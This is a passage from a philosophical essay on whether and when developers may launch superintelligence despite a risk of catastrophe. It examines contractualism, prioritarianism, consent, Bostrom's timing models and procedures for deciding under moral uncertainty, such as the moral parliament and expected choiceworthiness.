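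People exposed to a risk may still have a complaint even if the outcome is good. In Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, who never notices her. On several plausible accounts, Beth wrongs Adam, whether or not the risk itself harms him. Similarly, a developer who launched despite a 30% risk of catastrophe and succeeded might still have wronged everyone they put at risk.

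### When permitted risks add up

Thresholds also lead to a puzzle, which Smith and Jackson raised in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). A skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. Shooting him is permissible if he is doing it on purpose but not if he is innocent, and nobody knows for certain which is true. Suppose the rule allows shooting when the chance of innocence is below 5%.

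A problem arises if two skiers, each with a 4% chance of being innocent, threaten separate groups. The rule allows shooting either skier. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, so the rule seems to prohibit shooting both. It is hard to see how someone could be permitted to shoot each skier but not both.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that constraints protect individual people. Each skier has a right not to be shot on weak evidence, and neither shot violates that right. There is a 7.8% chance that at least one skier is innocent, but the pair is not a further person with a right of its own, so they conclude that both shots are permissible.

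This reply depends on the two skiers being different people. A developer that releases one AI model after another endangers the same people every time. Suppose that each person has a right against any risk of death above 5%, and that each release carries an independent 0.5% risk. No single release exceeds that limit, but after 20 releases each person has faced a total risk of 9.5%. Protecting each person individually is therefore a reason to combine the risks from all 20 releases. It also matters little to the person at risk whether one company made all 20 releases or five companies made four each.

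A focus on protecting individuals gives little basis for objecting to a very small risk of extinction. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, each person's risk of death from it is also one in a million, about the same as from driving a few hundred kilometres. Few people would object to that risk on their own behalf. A strong objection, if there is one, has to rest on the total number of deaths or the loss of humanity's future, and individual rights don't account for either.

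### Judging by prospects or by results

Contractualists do not need a fixed threshold, because they compare the complaints people would have against each option. They disagree about whether to judge those complaints ex ante, by people's prospects, or ex post, by the results. Frick is the main defender of the ex ante view, in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains Frick's view and then argues against it.

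In Frick's example, a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines. The crippling vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one leg in each. The chancy vaccine gives each child a separate 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. The selective vaccine fully protects 999,000 children and does nothing for the other 1,000, whose names the doctors know.

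A contractualist who judges ex post would choose the vaccine that paralyses a leg over the one that carries a risk of death. About 1,000 children would die with the riskier vaccine, and although nobody knows which ones, some almost certainly will. A child who dies has a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg.

Frick instead judges ex ante and chooses the chancy vaccine. He asks what a doctor should do for a single child, Ann, if only her interests mattered. In Rüger's illustration, a healthy life is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The crippling vaccine is worth 8 to Ann and the chancy one 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so the doctor should give her the chancy one. The same reasoning applies to every other child. Frick still rejects the selective vaccine, because the doctors could not tell the 1,000 named children that it was in their interests.

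Rüger thinks the argument, though seductive, has implications that contractualists cannot accept. In his counterexample, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. He will fire either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose splinters will disfigure the occupants and lower the value of each one's life from 10 to 9.5. If everyone knows that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists of both kinds would spare her, because death is a much greater burden than disfigurement.

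If the boxes are instead painted opaque, nobody knows who is in which. Firing at the ordinary box then gives each hostage a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed, worth 9.62 on average, compared with 9.52 for firing at the others. Ex ante contractualists would now have to let the villain kill someone to spare 25 people a lesser injury. Rüger cannot see why painting the boxes should make that acceptable. Contractualism was meant to rule out trading one person's life for small benefits to many others, but the ex ante version allows that trade here because nobody knows who the victim is.

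*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma for contractualism. If people can object on the basis of actual outcomes, most public policies that carry risk become hard to justify. If they can object only on the basis of their prospects, contractualism starts to look like ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms that happen and the risks people have to live under.

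*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints only for objective risk, not for risk that merely reflects our ignorance. On this view, painting the boxes would make no difference, since it is already settled who will die if the villain fires at the ordinary one. Similarly, if a finished AI system's training has already determined whether it will turn on people, a developer's 10% estimate may mostly reflect ignorance. The objective risk could be close to zero or close to one, and people's complaints would be correspondingly weak or strong. But a developer who doesn't know which gets little practical guidance from this view.

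An AI catastrophe also differs from the vaccine case because everyone shares the same fate. If a launch carries a 5% risk of extinction, there is a 95% chance that it kills nobody. A contractualist who judges by outcomes must decide how much weight to give the victims' complaint when there will probably be no victims. If she multiplies the complaint by 5%, she is judging by prospects again. If she counts it in full, even a remote chance of catastrophe would be enough to prohibit an act.

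If the launch eventually succeeds, however, delay will almost certainly have had victims, because some of the people who died during the wait would have lived to be cured if the launch had come sooner. So judging by outcomes does not clearly favour waiting, even though it looks like the cautious approach in the vaccine case. To justify caution on this approach, one has to add that killing people is worse than failing to save them.

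Compensation raises another difficulty for judging a risk only by people's prospects beforehand. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer argues that people harmed by useful but risky activities should receive reasonable compensation, and that this ex ante view cannot explain why. If all that matters is that the gamble was in your interest at the start, you have no claim when you lose. Society can permit ordinary technologies and compensate the people they harm, but a developer risking extinction cannot offer compensation because nobody would be left to receive it.

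### No launch date is best for everyone

Suppose the only options are to launch AI now or never. On Bostrom's assumptions, launching now at a 30% risk of killing everyone gives each person an expected 0.7 × 1,400 = 980 years of life. That is far more than anyone, even a newborn, can otherwise expect. Frick's ex ante reasoning would then seem to justify the launch to every person alive.

Waiting changes this, because people differ in how long they can afford to wait. In the timing formula, P = m/(m + λ), m can stand for one person's yearly chance of death. A healthy young adult in a rich country might have an m of about 0.1%, while a frail person in their eighties might have one of 10%. If the risk again starts at 30% and halves every five years (λ = 0.139), their interests are far apart:

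| Yearly chance of death | Best risk at launch | Best wait | Chance of living to see success: launch now | Launch after 4 years | Launch after 27 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 27 years | 70% | 82% | 97% |
| 1% | 6.7% | 10.8 years | 70% | 80% | 76% |
| 2.5% | 15% | 4.9 years | 70% | 75% | 51% |
| 10% | 42% | None | 70% | 55% | 7% |

The figures for the young are rough. Bostrom's fuller formula, which counts the years lived before the launch, lowers the first row's launch risk to 0.2% and lengthens the wait to 36 years. But nobody's chance of dying stays at 0.1% for decades. If it doubles every eight years, as it roughly does for adults, the fuller formula gives a wait of about 17 years and a launch risk of 2.7%. The young would still do best to wait much longer than the old.

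Under Frick's principle, we should choose an option that is best for everyone, but no launch date is best for everyone. A contractualist would then look for the date that minimises the strongest complaint. Suppose we measure a person's complaint by how much a date lowers their chance of seeing a successful launch, compared with the date that is best for them. Among the four people in the table, a launch after about four years is the fairest by this measure. It lowers the chances of the youngest and the oldest by about 14 percentage points each, and the risk at launch is 17%.

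That date depends heavily on who is included. Including one patient who expects to live only another year moves the fairest date to less than six months from now, when the risk is still 28%. The number of young people on the other side makes no difference, because contractualists consider complaints one at a time. Refusing to add up small benefits normally protects a person from being sacrificed for the majority, but here it lets one dying patient's interest in speed set the risk for billions.

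A contractualist could avoid this by holding that people have a stronger complaint against being killed by a launch than against dying of a disease while others delay the launch. The young person's complaint would then count for more, and the launch date would be later. How much later depends on how much worse killing is than failing to save, which the timing formula doesn't include.

People of the same age can also disagree, because some are more willing to gamble than others. Scharding (2020) objects to common risk thresholds because some people could reasonably reject them, and proposes using the population's average attitude to risk instead. Averaging would produce a single limit, but the most cautious people would still face risks they reject. A research project at Stockholm University treats the attitudes of the person at risk as evidence of how much they value what a right protects,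 so the right's strength varies from person to person. But a risk that falls on everyone at once cannot be limited differently for each person.

### Priority to the worse off

Many philosophers and economists give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, a view known as prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because people who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. Those who are old or sick also cannot wait for better odds.

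Poorer people are likely, on average, to die sooner than richer people, so they may have less reason to wait. Bostrom points out that life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Because poor countries have younger populations, the gap is smaller when measured by the years that people now alive have left, but it does not disappear.

It is less clear whether old people count as badly off, since they have few years left but have already had many. Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived longer weakens a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without treatment, and a single dose that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have the stronger claim. He finds it more plausible to judge how badly off people are by their total lifespans. In rich countries, people around 80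 have the shortest expected total lifespans, because younger people can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress and the very oldest have already outlived most of their generation. Comparing total lifespans therefore again gives more weight to older people, who want an earlier launch.

By contrast, the view Bostrom calls the "full cup" favors a considerably later launch. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but that years beyond that add little, as if a life were a cup that could only hold so much. The possible 1,400 years of life would then be worth much less, although a better quality of life would still count. A failed launch would deprive the young of years they were likely to have, while most older people have already had their share.

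Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with what usually comes with it, such as illness, loneliness and the loss of friends. If superintelligence restored people's health, he sees no reason why their years should stop being valuable at 70. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people deciding on their behalf underestimated how much they wanted to live.

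That is good evidence against the claim that life after 70 has little value, but weaker evidence about how to share out a risk. Someone can think an 80-year-old's future years are precious and still think it worse for a catastrophe to kill a five-year-old, who has had much less life.

Bostrom's argument from priority also depends on measuring how badly off people are before the launch. If we measure by how their lives turn out instead, the worst off include every young child killed in a failed launch. Some children would also die during a delay, but far fewer than if the launch killed all of them. A prioritarian who judges by outcomes may therefore have reason to be more cautious. Even by Bostrom's measure, the poor gain from speed only if the benefits reach them, and his analysis leaves out how benefits are distributed between countries.

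### A deal that kills most people

In a footnote, Bostrom explains that his probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. One critic bases an objection on this. Suppose we could give 3% of people a lifespan of 1,400 years by killing the other 97%, chosen at random. In Bostrom's first model, this trade is exactly as good as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone, because each person has the same prospects in both cases. Almost everyone would find the trade horrifying. Yet the launch seems worse to anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the trade leaves survivors who could rebuild.

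Bostrom replied that the model only shows when a launch raises life expectancy and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models include considerations that the first one omits. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences are equally good. The lottery also leaves some people dead and others with very long lives, which matters to those who care about equality of outcomes as well as chances.

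The critic answered that the objection also applies to the later models, with smaller numbers. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, Bostrom's timing model favours launching when the risk is still 32%. The equivalent deal would kill about a third of humanity to benefit the rest.

Bostrom is right that killing by lottery is worse than taking a risk in the hope that nobody dies. But the deal is still horrifying if the deaths are a side effect. Suppose a chemical released into the world's water supply would give two-thirds of people very long lives and poison the rest. Nobody would need to intend the deaths or use them to produce the benefit, and each person's life expectancy would rise. Very few people would therefore think it permissible to release the chemical without asking. A company that launches a system also does more than let technology progress.

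His point about equality identifies a real difference. The chemical kills a third of humanity to benefit the rest, whereas in a launch everyone wins or loses together. The objection therefore doesn't prove that a launch at 32% is as bad as killing a third of humanity, but it does show that a rise in everyone's life expectancy falls well short of justifying the launch.

### Consent

In Bostrom's surgery analogy, the patient decides whether to have the operation. A surgeon who operated on a competent adult without asking would wrong him, even if the operation was in his interest and went well. The developer of a superintelligence is in the surgeon's position, with 8 billion patients. Weighing the risks and benefits in advance can show at most that the operation would be good for them, not that they have agreed to it.

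The medical standard of informed consent is hard to extend to projects that affect everyone. Häggström takes this point from a 2006 paper by Hansson. If each person could veto a project, no large project could go ahead, and much of the technological progress that has made people richer would have been impossible. Without a veto, people have no right to opt out, so Hansson thinks it is wrong to speak of informed consent.

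Häggström concludes that the medical standard is unsuitable but that developers still need some form of collective consent. He wants democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, and says nothing like this exists today. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would go too far, but asks for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence.

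A majority vote cannot do everything that individual consent does. If 60% of the world voted to launch, more than 3 billion people would still face a risk they had not accepted. If each of them has an individual right not to be exposed to it, the majority cannot waive that right for them. The vote would address a different complaint, that a handful of executives had decided for everyone. That matters a great deal, but the minority could still object to the size of the risk.

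There is also no worldwide electorate. Voters in the United States could authorise an American company to endanger Americans, but not to endanger people in India or Nigeria, and young children cannot vote anywhere. Opinion polls are not a substitute, because people who tell a pollster that AI worries them have not said what risk they would accept for a cure for dementia, and answering a survey does not authorise anyone to act.

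Defenders of an early launch can add that nobody consented to waiting either. A dying patient might ask why healthy voters should decide that she must go without a cure. One answer is that a company needs permission to endanger people but not to leave a system switched off. This answer works for a company that chooses to wait, but less well for a government that bans others from building the system, because the ban stops them from offering the patient a chance of rescue. The government could reply that the rescue would endanger everyone else, and that she has no right to impose that danger on them.

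It is also unclear how voters could be well informed when experts disagree so widely about the risk. A partial answer comes from medicine, where patients can agree to an experimental treatment with unknown odds as long as their doctors tell them the odds are unknown. Voters could likewise agree to a risk of unknown size if developers disclosed what they had tested, what they had failed to rule out and how much their own staff disagreed.

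If consent is required, delay has a value that the timing models leave out. Even if safety research made no progress in that time, a year's delay would still allow time to inform people and ask for their consent. Voters can also reverse a decision to wait at the next election, but they could not undo a failed launch.

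## How to decide when unsure which moral theory is right

Suppose a developer must choose whether to launch, wait or renounce. She has 50% credence (degree of belief) in a theory that counts only the welfare of existing people, 20% in the impersonal view, and 30% in a theory of people's rights. The table gives invented scores for how choiceworthy each option is on each theory.

| Theory | Credence | Launch | Wait | Renounce |
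|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people's welfare | 50% | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Impersonal view | 20% | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Rights | 30% | −50 | −10 | 0 |

For existing people, launching now is best, because they lose a little if she waits and a lot if she renounces. On the impersonal view, waiting is best, because a hurried launch puts too much of the future at risk and renouncing gives up some of what could make the future good. On the rights theory, renouncing is best, because it wrongs nobody, while launching now is a serious wrong and a safer launch later is a smaller one. She has to choose one of these options even though the theories disagree about which is best.

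### Whether moral doubt should affect the choice

Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, hold that what people ought to do depends on which moral theory is true and on their evidence about ordinary facts, but not on their beliefs about morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this view externalism.

Weatherson argues that anyone who hedges between moral theories must want to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks this makes a fetish of rightness, because good people care about the things that make acts right, such as other people's safety. Harman argues that if what we ought to do depended on our moral beliefs, ignorance of basic moral truths would excuse wrongdoing, and she thinks it doesn't.

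In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend the opposite view with the case of Susan, a doctor who has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a woman, Anne, and a chimpanzee, Charlotte. The whole vial would either save Anne but leave her disabled, with a welfare of 50, or cure Charlotte completely, with a welfare of 100. If Susan splits the vial, both patients survive, each with a welfare of 49. She thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare matters as much as a human's and that it doesn't matter at all.

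Splitting the vial is certain to be slightly wrong, since it scores 49 against a possible 50 on one view and 98 against 100 on the other. But giving either patient the whole vial has a 50% chance of being very seriously wrong, which MacAskill and colleagues think would be reckless. So in one sense it seems Susan ought to split the vial, even though she knows that another option is better under whichever theory is true.

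MacAskill and colleagues reply to Weatherson that a decent person can care both about other people's safety and about whether she is acting rightly. Someone who cared only about other people's safety would have no motive to change her concerns on discovering that she had been wrong about morality. They leave open whether the credences that matter are those a person's evidence supports. If so, Harman's worry is easier to answer, because feeling certain would not excuse a zealot who has ignored every argument against his view.

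Externalists may still be right about how to judge the developer afterwards. If launching really violates people's rights, weighing the theories carefully beforehand doesn't make it permissible. But she can't follow the advice to act on the true theory, because she doesn't know which one it is.

### Following the most credible theory

The simplest procedure is to act on the theory one finds most credible and ignore the rest. Philosophers call it My Favourite Theory, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended it in 2014. The developer finds the theory about existing people's welfare most credible, so under this procedure she should launch, even though she thinks there is a 30% chance that launching gravely violates rights.

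Her answer also depends on how she counts theories. Views about existing people's welfare differ in their discount rates and in the value they place on extra years of life. If she splits her 50% equally between two such views, each gets 25%, so the rights theory becomes her favourite at 30% and she should renounce. Gustafsson and Torpman would count the two views separately unless she was certain she would never face a choice where their implications differed. Different discount rates can produce very different launch dates, so in her case views with different rates would usually count as separate theories.

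A similar rule, My Favourite Option, is to choose the act most likely to be right. Splitting a theory into versions then makes no difference, as long as the versions agree on which act is right. The developer thinks launching is 50% likely to be right, renouncing 30% and waiting 20%, so she should again launch. But the rule doesn't take into account how wrong each act would be. Waiting comes last, even though it's nearly as good as launching on the welfare theory and far better than launching on the other two.

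Catholic theologians argued about a similar problem in the seventeenth century. The Jansenists held that people should avoid any act with even a small chance of being wrong. If every option except a theory's best one counts as wrong, that rule would forbid everything the developer could do. The Jesuits, who were more permissive, would allow an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it, so the developer could launch if each principle had a 50% chance of being right.

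Gustafsson later changed his mind. His *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) shows that the procedure can commit a person to a plan that is worse on every theory she takes seriously. Suppose she divides her credence equally between two theories and is about to read a paper that will raise one of them to 60%, but she doesn't know which. She will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a bold one, worth 5 on the theory the paper supports and 1 on the other. Under My Favourite Theory, she should choose the bold option whichever theory the paper supports.

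If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the paper supports it, so her plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average, while always choosing the safe option is worth 4. The same calculation applies if the second theory is true. So she can know in advance, without comparing the two theories' scales, that her plan has the lower expected value according to whichever theory is true.

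Gustafsson shows that the problem affects other procedures that avoid comparing how much is at stake on different theories. When two theories disagree about two options, such a procedure can use little except which theory is more credible. This is awkward for him because he also thinks that comparing stakes across theories seems arbitrary.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to treat doubt about morality much like doubt about facts. Their default procedure is to multiply an option's score on each theory by one's credence in that theory, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total. For the developer, the totals are:

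- Launch: 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × (−50) = −10
- Wait: 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.3 × (−10) = 21
- Renounce: 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.3 × 0 = 12

According to this sum, she should wait. But the sum only makes sense if a point on one theory is worth the same as a point on another, and the table doesn't guarantee that. A theory may rank the options and determine the relative sizes of the gaps between them without setting a unit, just as the same temperatures have different numbers in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

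She can make any of the three options come out best by changing only the exchange rates between the theories. Suppose she divides all the impersonal scores by 100 and all the rights scores by 50. Each theory still ranks the options in the same order, with the gaps in the same proportions, but the totals become 4.7 for launching, 4.14 for waiting and 0.12 for renouncing, so launching has the highest total. If she instead multiplies the original rights scores by five, renouncing wins with 12 against 9 for waiting.

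The original verdict isn't especially sensitive to scaling. If she divides the impersonal and rights scores by the same number, launching beats waiting only when that number exceeds 32. But she would need a reason to think the correct number is below 32, and the scores alone don't give her one. Brian Hedden thinks the theories' scores can't be compared in this way, and he takes this as an argument for externalism.

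### Putting theories on one scale

One way to compare two theories is to find something that is good on both. A year of life for an existing person is good on both the welfare theory and the impersonal view, so the developer could give that year the same value on each. On the impersonal view, the lives of future people count as well. If humanity's survival would allow a hundred people to live for every person alive today, extinction would be about a hundred times as bad on the impersonal view as on the welfare theory. This method gives her no good reason to divide the impersonal scores by 100.

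A defender of the person-affecting view might object that this makes the decision follow whichever theory counts more people. Gustafsson makes a similar point about total utilitarianism, which aims at the highest total well-being, and average utilitarianism, which aims at the highest average. If a unit of average well-being counts the same as a unit of total well-being, average utilitarianism has almost no influence on most choices.

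Rights-based theories are even harder to include, because they may share no unit with other theories. Many of them classify acts as permitted or forbidden without implying that one wrong is five times as bad as another. Even the −50 and −10 in the developer's table are more precise than such a theory supports.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest that moral theories may all be claims about a single scale of choiceworthiness, just as two people's guesses about a mountain's height are both claims about metres. Critics reply that choiceworthiness scores may only be a convenient way to record how a theory ranks gambles. They also ask what evidence could distinguish two theories that support the same choice in every case and differ only in how high they place the stakes.

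A third strategy is to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence. Ted Lockhart proposed making the gap between the best and worst available options the same size under every theory. If the developer scores the worst option 0 and the best 1 under each theory, waiting comes out best. In 2020, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord instead proposed equalising the variance, which measures how widely a theory's scores are spread.

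On the welfare theory, the average score is 6, so launching is 4 above the average, waiting is 2 above and renouncing is 6 below. The variance is the average of the squared distances, about 18.7, and its square root is 4.3. Dividing the distances by 4.3 gives normalised scores of 0.93 for launching, 0.46 for waiting and −1.39 for renouncing. The developer does the same for the other two theories and weights the results by her credences as before.

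For theories that only rank options, MacAskill has suggested using a voting method called the Borda rule. Under each theory, an option gains a point for every option ranked below it and loses a point for every option ranked above it. The decision-maker then weights each theory's points by her credence in that theory.

| Procedure | Launch | Wait | Renounce | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | 50% | 20% | 30% | Launch |
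| Expected choiceworthiness, original scores | −10 | 21 | 12 | Wait |
| Expected choiceworthiness, rescaled | 4.7 | 4.14 | 0.12 | Launch |
| Equal ranges | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.42 | Wait |
| Equal variances | −0.21 | 0.60 | −0.38 | Wait |
| Borda rule | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | Wait |

Waiting does well on the last three procedures because it comes first or second on every theory. But when the developer equalises the variances, adding an option she would never choose can change the result. Suppose she notices a fourth option, launching with no safeguards at all, which scores 5 on the welfare theory, −1,000 on the impersonal view and −500 on rights. She would never choose it, because it is worse than an ordinary launch on all three. But its very low scores greatly increase the variance of the impersonal and rights theories, so equalising the variances makes those theories' differences between the other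 options small. The new totals are 0.79 for launching, 0.62 for waiting and −0.44 for renouncing, so she now launches instead of waiting.

One remedy is to equalise the theories' variance across every possible option, not just the available ones. But there are infinitely many possible options, so MacAskill and colleagues need a rule for how much each one counts, and Gustafsson objects that they don't justify theirs. The developer's verdict therefore depends on how she compares the theories' scales, and every proposed method for doing so has a serious flaw.

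She could also be unsure which procedure to use, then unsure how to handle that doubt, and so on without end. Weatherson thinks this regress defeats the whole project. Andrew Sepielli replies that considering some of one's doubts can still be more rational than considering none. Philip Trammell has proved that, under fairly strong assumptions, the rival procedures eventually agree at higher levels of doubt.

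### The moral parliament

In the parliamentary approach, each theory sends delegates to an imagined parliament in proportion to one's credence in it, and the delegates bargain before they vote. Bostrom (2009) sketched this idea, which he was developing with Toby Ord, and called it "a kind of metaphor". Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, propose a voting rule for it. The delegates believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to offer small groups something, since every vote against it raises the chance of an outcome it dislikes. The option with the most votes actually wins, so there is no danger of ending up with one that hardly any delegates supported.

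The developer's parliament might have 50 welfare delegates, 20 impersonal delegates and 30 rights delegates. If they don't bargain, they face a 50% chance of launching, a 20% chance of waiting and a 30% chance of renouncing. That lottery is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.6 to the welfare delegates, while waiting for certain is worth 8. The lottery is worth 38 to the impersonal delegates, against 100 for waiting, and −27 to the rights delegates, against −10. All 100 delegates would therefore do better by agreeing to wait, and they can see this without comparing points across theories.

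The agreement depends on how long the wait is. If a longer delay lowered the welfare score of waiting below 6.25, the welfare delegates would do better with the lottery, and the others would have to offer them a shorter delay.

Newberry and Ord show how the procedures differ with the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that pigs matter but clams don't, 10% that all animals matter, and 20% that eating pork is always wrong. If she follows her favourite theory, she orders the pie, which she would enjoy most. If she picks the option most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being so. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to settle on the curry, which few delegates would choose first but none would strongly oppose.

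They also argue that a parliament is better at finding compromises than expected choiceworthiness is. Suppose a person thinks two theories are equally likely to be right. One option scores 10 on the first theory and 1 on the second, another scores 1 and 10, and a compromise scores 6 on both. The compromise has the highest expected choiceworthiness only if a point on the second theory is worth between 0.8 and 1.25 points on the first. If the compromise scores 5 on both, it doesn't have the highest expected choiceworthiness at any exchange rate.

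But Newberry and Ord's own voting rule only partly fixes this. An even lottery between the two extreme options is worth 5.5 to each side, so delegates who go by expected value would accept the compromise worth 6 and refuse the one worth 5.

Bostrom has used the idea of a moral parliament to defend his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. He told critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view, or a caucus in a moral parliament, so its implications were worth working out. One critic replied that a single faction seemed to have seized control of Bostrom's own parliament.

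Bostrom's reply is a fair reason to do the calculation. But if a caucus states only its preferred launch date, the other delegates have little to bargain with, because they don't know how much it would lose at other dates. In the earlier example, existing people lost little by waiting ten years instead of five, so their delegates could easily concede the extra delay. Estimates of the losses from further delay matter more to a parliament than the best date does, and models like Bostrom's can provide them.

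In the parliament, as in elections, the outcome can depend on which pair of options is considered. Suppose three theories have equal credence. From best to worst, the first ranks the options launch, wait, renounce; the second ranks them wait, renounce, launch; and the third ranks them renounce, launch, wait. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer launching to waiting, two-thirds prefer waiting to renouncing, and two-thirds prefer renouncing to launching.

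If delegates vote on one decision at a time, they may also miss trades in which a delegate gives way today on something that matters little under their theory in return for something important next year. Newberry and Ord note that a single vote covering every choice in a person's life would remove these problems, but nobody could work out its result.

### When an unlikely theory has enormous stakes

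Suppose the developer gives 0.1% credence to a theory on which launching at once scores 100,000 and the other options score 0, perhaps because a superintelligence would create vast numbers of happy minds. That adds 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 to launching's expected choiceworthiness, raising it from −10 to about 90. Launching at once then ranks well above the other options, but only because of a theory she considers almost certainly false.

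Philosophers call a decision procedure fanatical if a tiny chance of a good enough outcome can outweigh any certain good. The moral parliament resists fanaticism because a theory with 0.1% credence gets one delegate in a thousand, however high the stakes are according to that theory. Maximising expected choiceworthiness does not resist fanaticism if a theory's scores can grow without limit.

There are strong arguments for fanaticism, though it seems absurd to many people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple one. Suppose you can either benefit one person picked at random from a million or take a one-in-a-million chance of benefiting all of them slightly more. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way and would get more from the second option, so it seems better for everyone. But choosing it means giving up a guaranteed benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous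 one. The argument works for populations of any size.

Wilkinson (2022), and Beckstead and Thomas in related work, discuss arguments from the principle that an option should be better overall if it is better than the alternative for some group of people, considered separately, and equally good for everyone else. A view that gives less value to each additional person helped will sometimes violate this principle.

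Another difficulty comes from a result Beckstead published in 2013. Suppose someone is certain to save a thousand lives and is offered a series of trades, each of which cuts the probability of success by 1% of its current value but hugely increases the number of lives saved. Each trade looks sensible on its own, but after 1,375 of them the probability is below one in a million. Someone who accepts them all ends up a fanatic, preferring a tiny chance of an enormous good to the certainty of saving a thousand lives. Someone who refuses at some point gives up an enormously larger good to avoid a 1% cut in the odds, which seems far too timid. And someone who approves of each trade but prefers the starting point to the end has circular preferences.

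One proposed limit is to ignore very small probabilities. With a cut-off of 1%, the developer could disregard the theory about happy minds. But if her 20% credence in the impersonal view is split evenly among 25 versions of that view, each gets 0.8%, and the same cut-off would remove them all. Ignored risks also add up over repeated releases, so a company could take on a large total risk without ever considering it. More refined cut-offs can lead people to pay for a series of trades that leaves them worse off.

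The other common proposal is to cap how much value an outcome can have. A cap is natural for wealth, as in most versions of Jones's model, but it makes less sense for lives, because saving a third person doesn't seem to matter less when two others are already safe. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if the value of saving lives has a ceiling, then for any probability p there is some number of lives such that a chance p of saving them is better than a chance 0.99p of saving any larger number, however large. If there is also a floor on how bad things can be, someone who thinks the world is already close to it will take extreme risks, because further disasters can make things only slightly worse.

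Accepting fanaticism also creates problems. A fanatic has to rate some gambles as better than every outcome they could produce, and will sometimes pay to avoid receiving information. MacAskill and colleagues respond that these problems also arise with doubt about facts, so they aren't a special objection to their way of handling moral doubt. That seems right, but it doesn't help the developer decide. A defender of launching also can't rely on an unlikely theory on which the benefits are enormous while dismissing equally unlikely theories on which launching is an enormous wrong.

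### Absolute prohibitions

If a theory forbids an act whatever the consequences, the act seems to be infinitely bad on that theory. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that slightly harms someone. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which the lie scores +9.99, and 1% in a theory on which lying is always wrong. If the lie scores minus infinity on the second theory, its expected score is also minus infinity, so Doug must let the ten people die.

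Doug should also have a tiny credence in a theory that absolutely forbids letting ten people die when he could save them. Keeping quiet would then be infinitely bad as well, so the procedure couldn't rank his options. The developer has the same problem if she gives any credence both to an absolute ban on endangering people without their consent and to an absolute duty to rescue the dying. Setting both credences to zero would be overconfident, since serious philosophers have defended absolute prohibitions and she can imagine evidence that would raise her credence in one.

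MacAskill and colleagues think that whatever solves fanaticism in general will probably solve this too, and they add two suggestions. Doug could treat the absolutist theory as a bare ranking and apply the Borda rule, which keeps the theory's influence in proportion to his credence in it. Or he could question the assumption that the two theories agree about the value of saving a life. If they instead agree about how bad a lie is, then saving lives has only infinitesimal value on the absolutist theory, enough to break ties between equally honest acts, and Doug should lie. MacAskill and colleagues find this way of matching the theories' scales less natural, but they think Doug should give it some credence, and even a credence much smaller than his credence in absolutism would be enough to let him lie.

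Other philosophers give the prohibition a finite weight from the start. Suppose the good of saving lives can never add up to more than 100 points, however many people survive, and killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. No number of lives saved could then justify killing someone for certain, so the prohibition still holds in the cases it was designed for. But a 10% chance of killing someone subtracts only 100 points, so any smaller risk could be worth taking to save enough people. The alternative is to rank avoiding violations above every other aim, which brings back the paralysis problem.

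A finite weight therefore seems possible, but only if the value of saving lives is capped, which has drawbacks. It also leaves open how the developer should count the deaths of many people. The 10% limit is for a single victim. If killing everyone counts as one violation, the same limit applies to her launch. But if each death subtracts another 1,000 points, the highest acceptable probability of killing all 8 billion people falls to one in 80 billion.

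## Whether moral uncertainty favours caution

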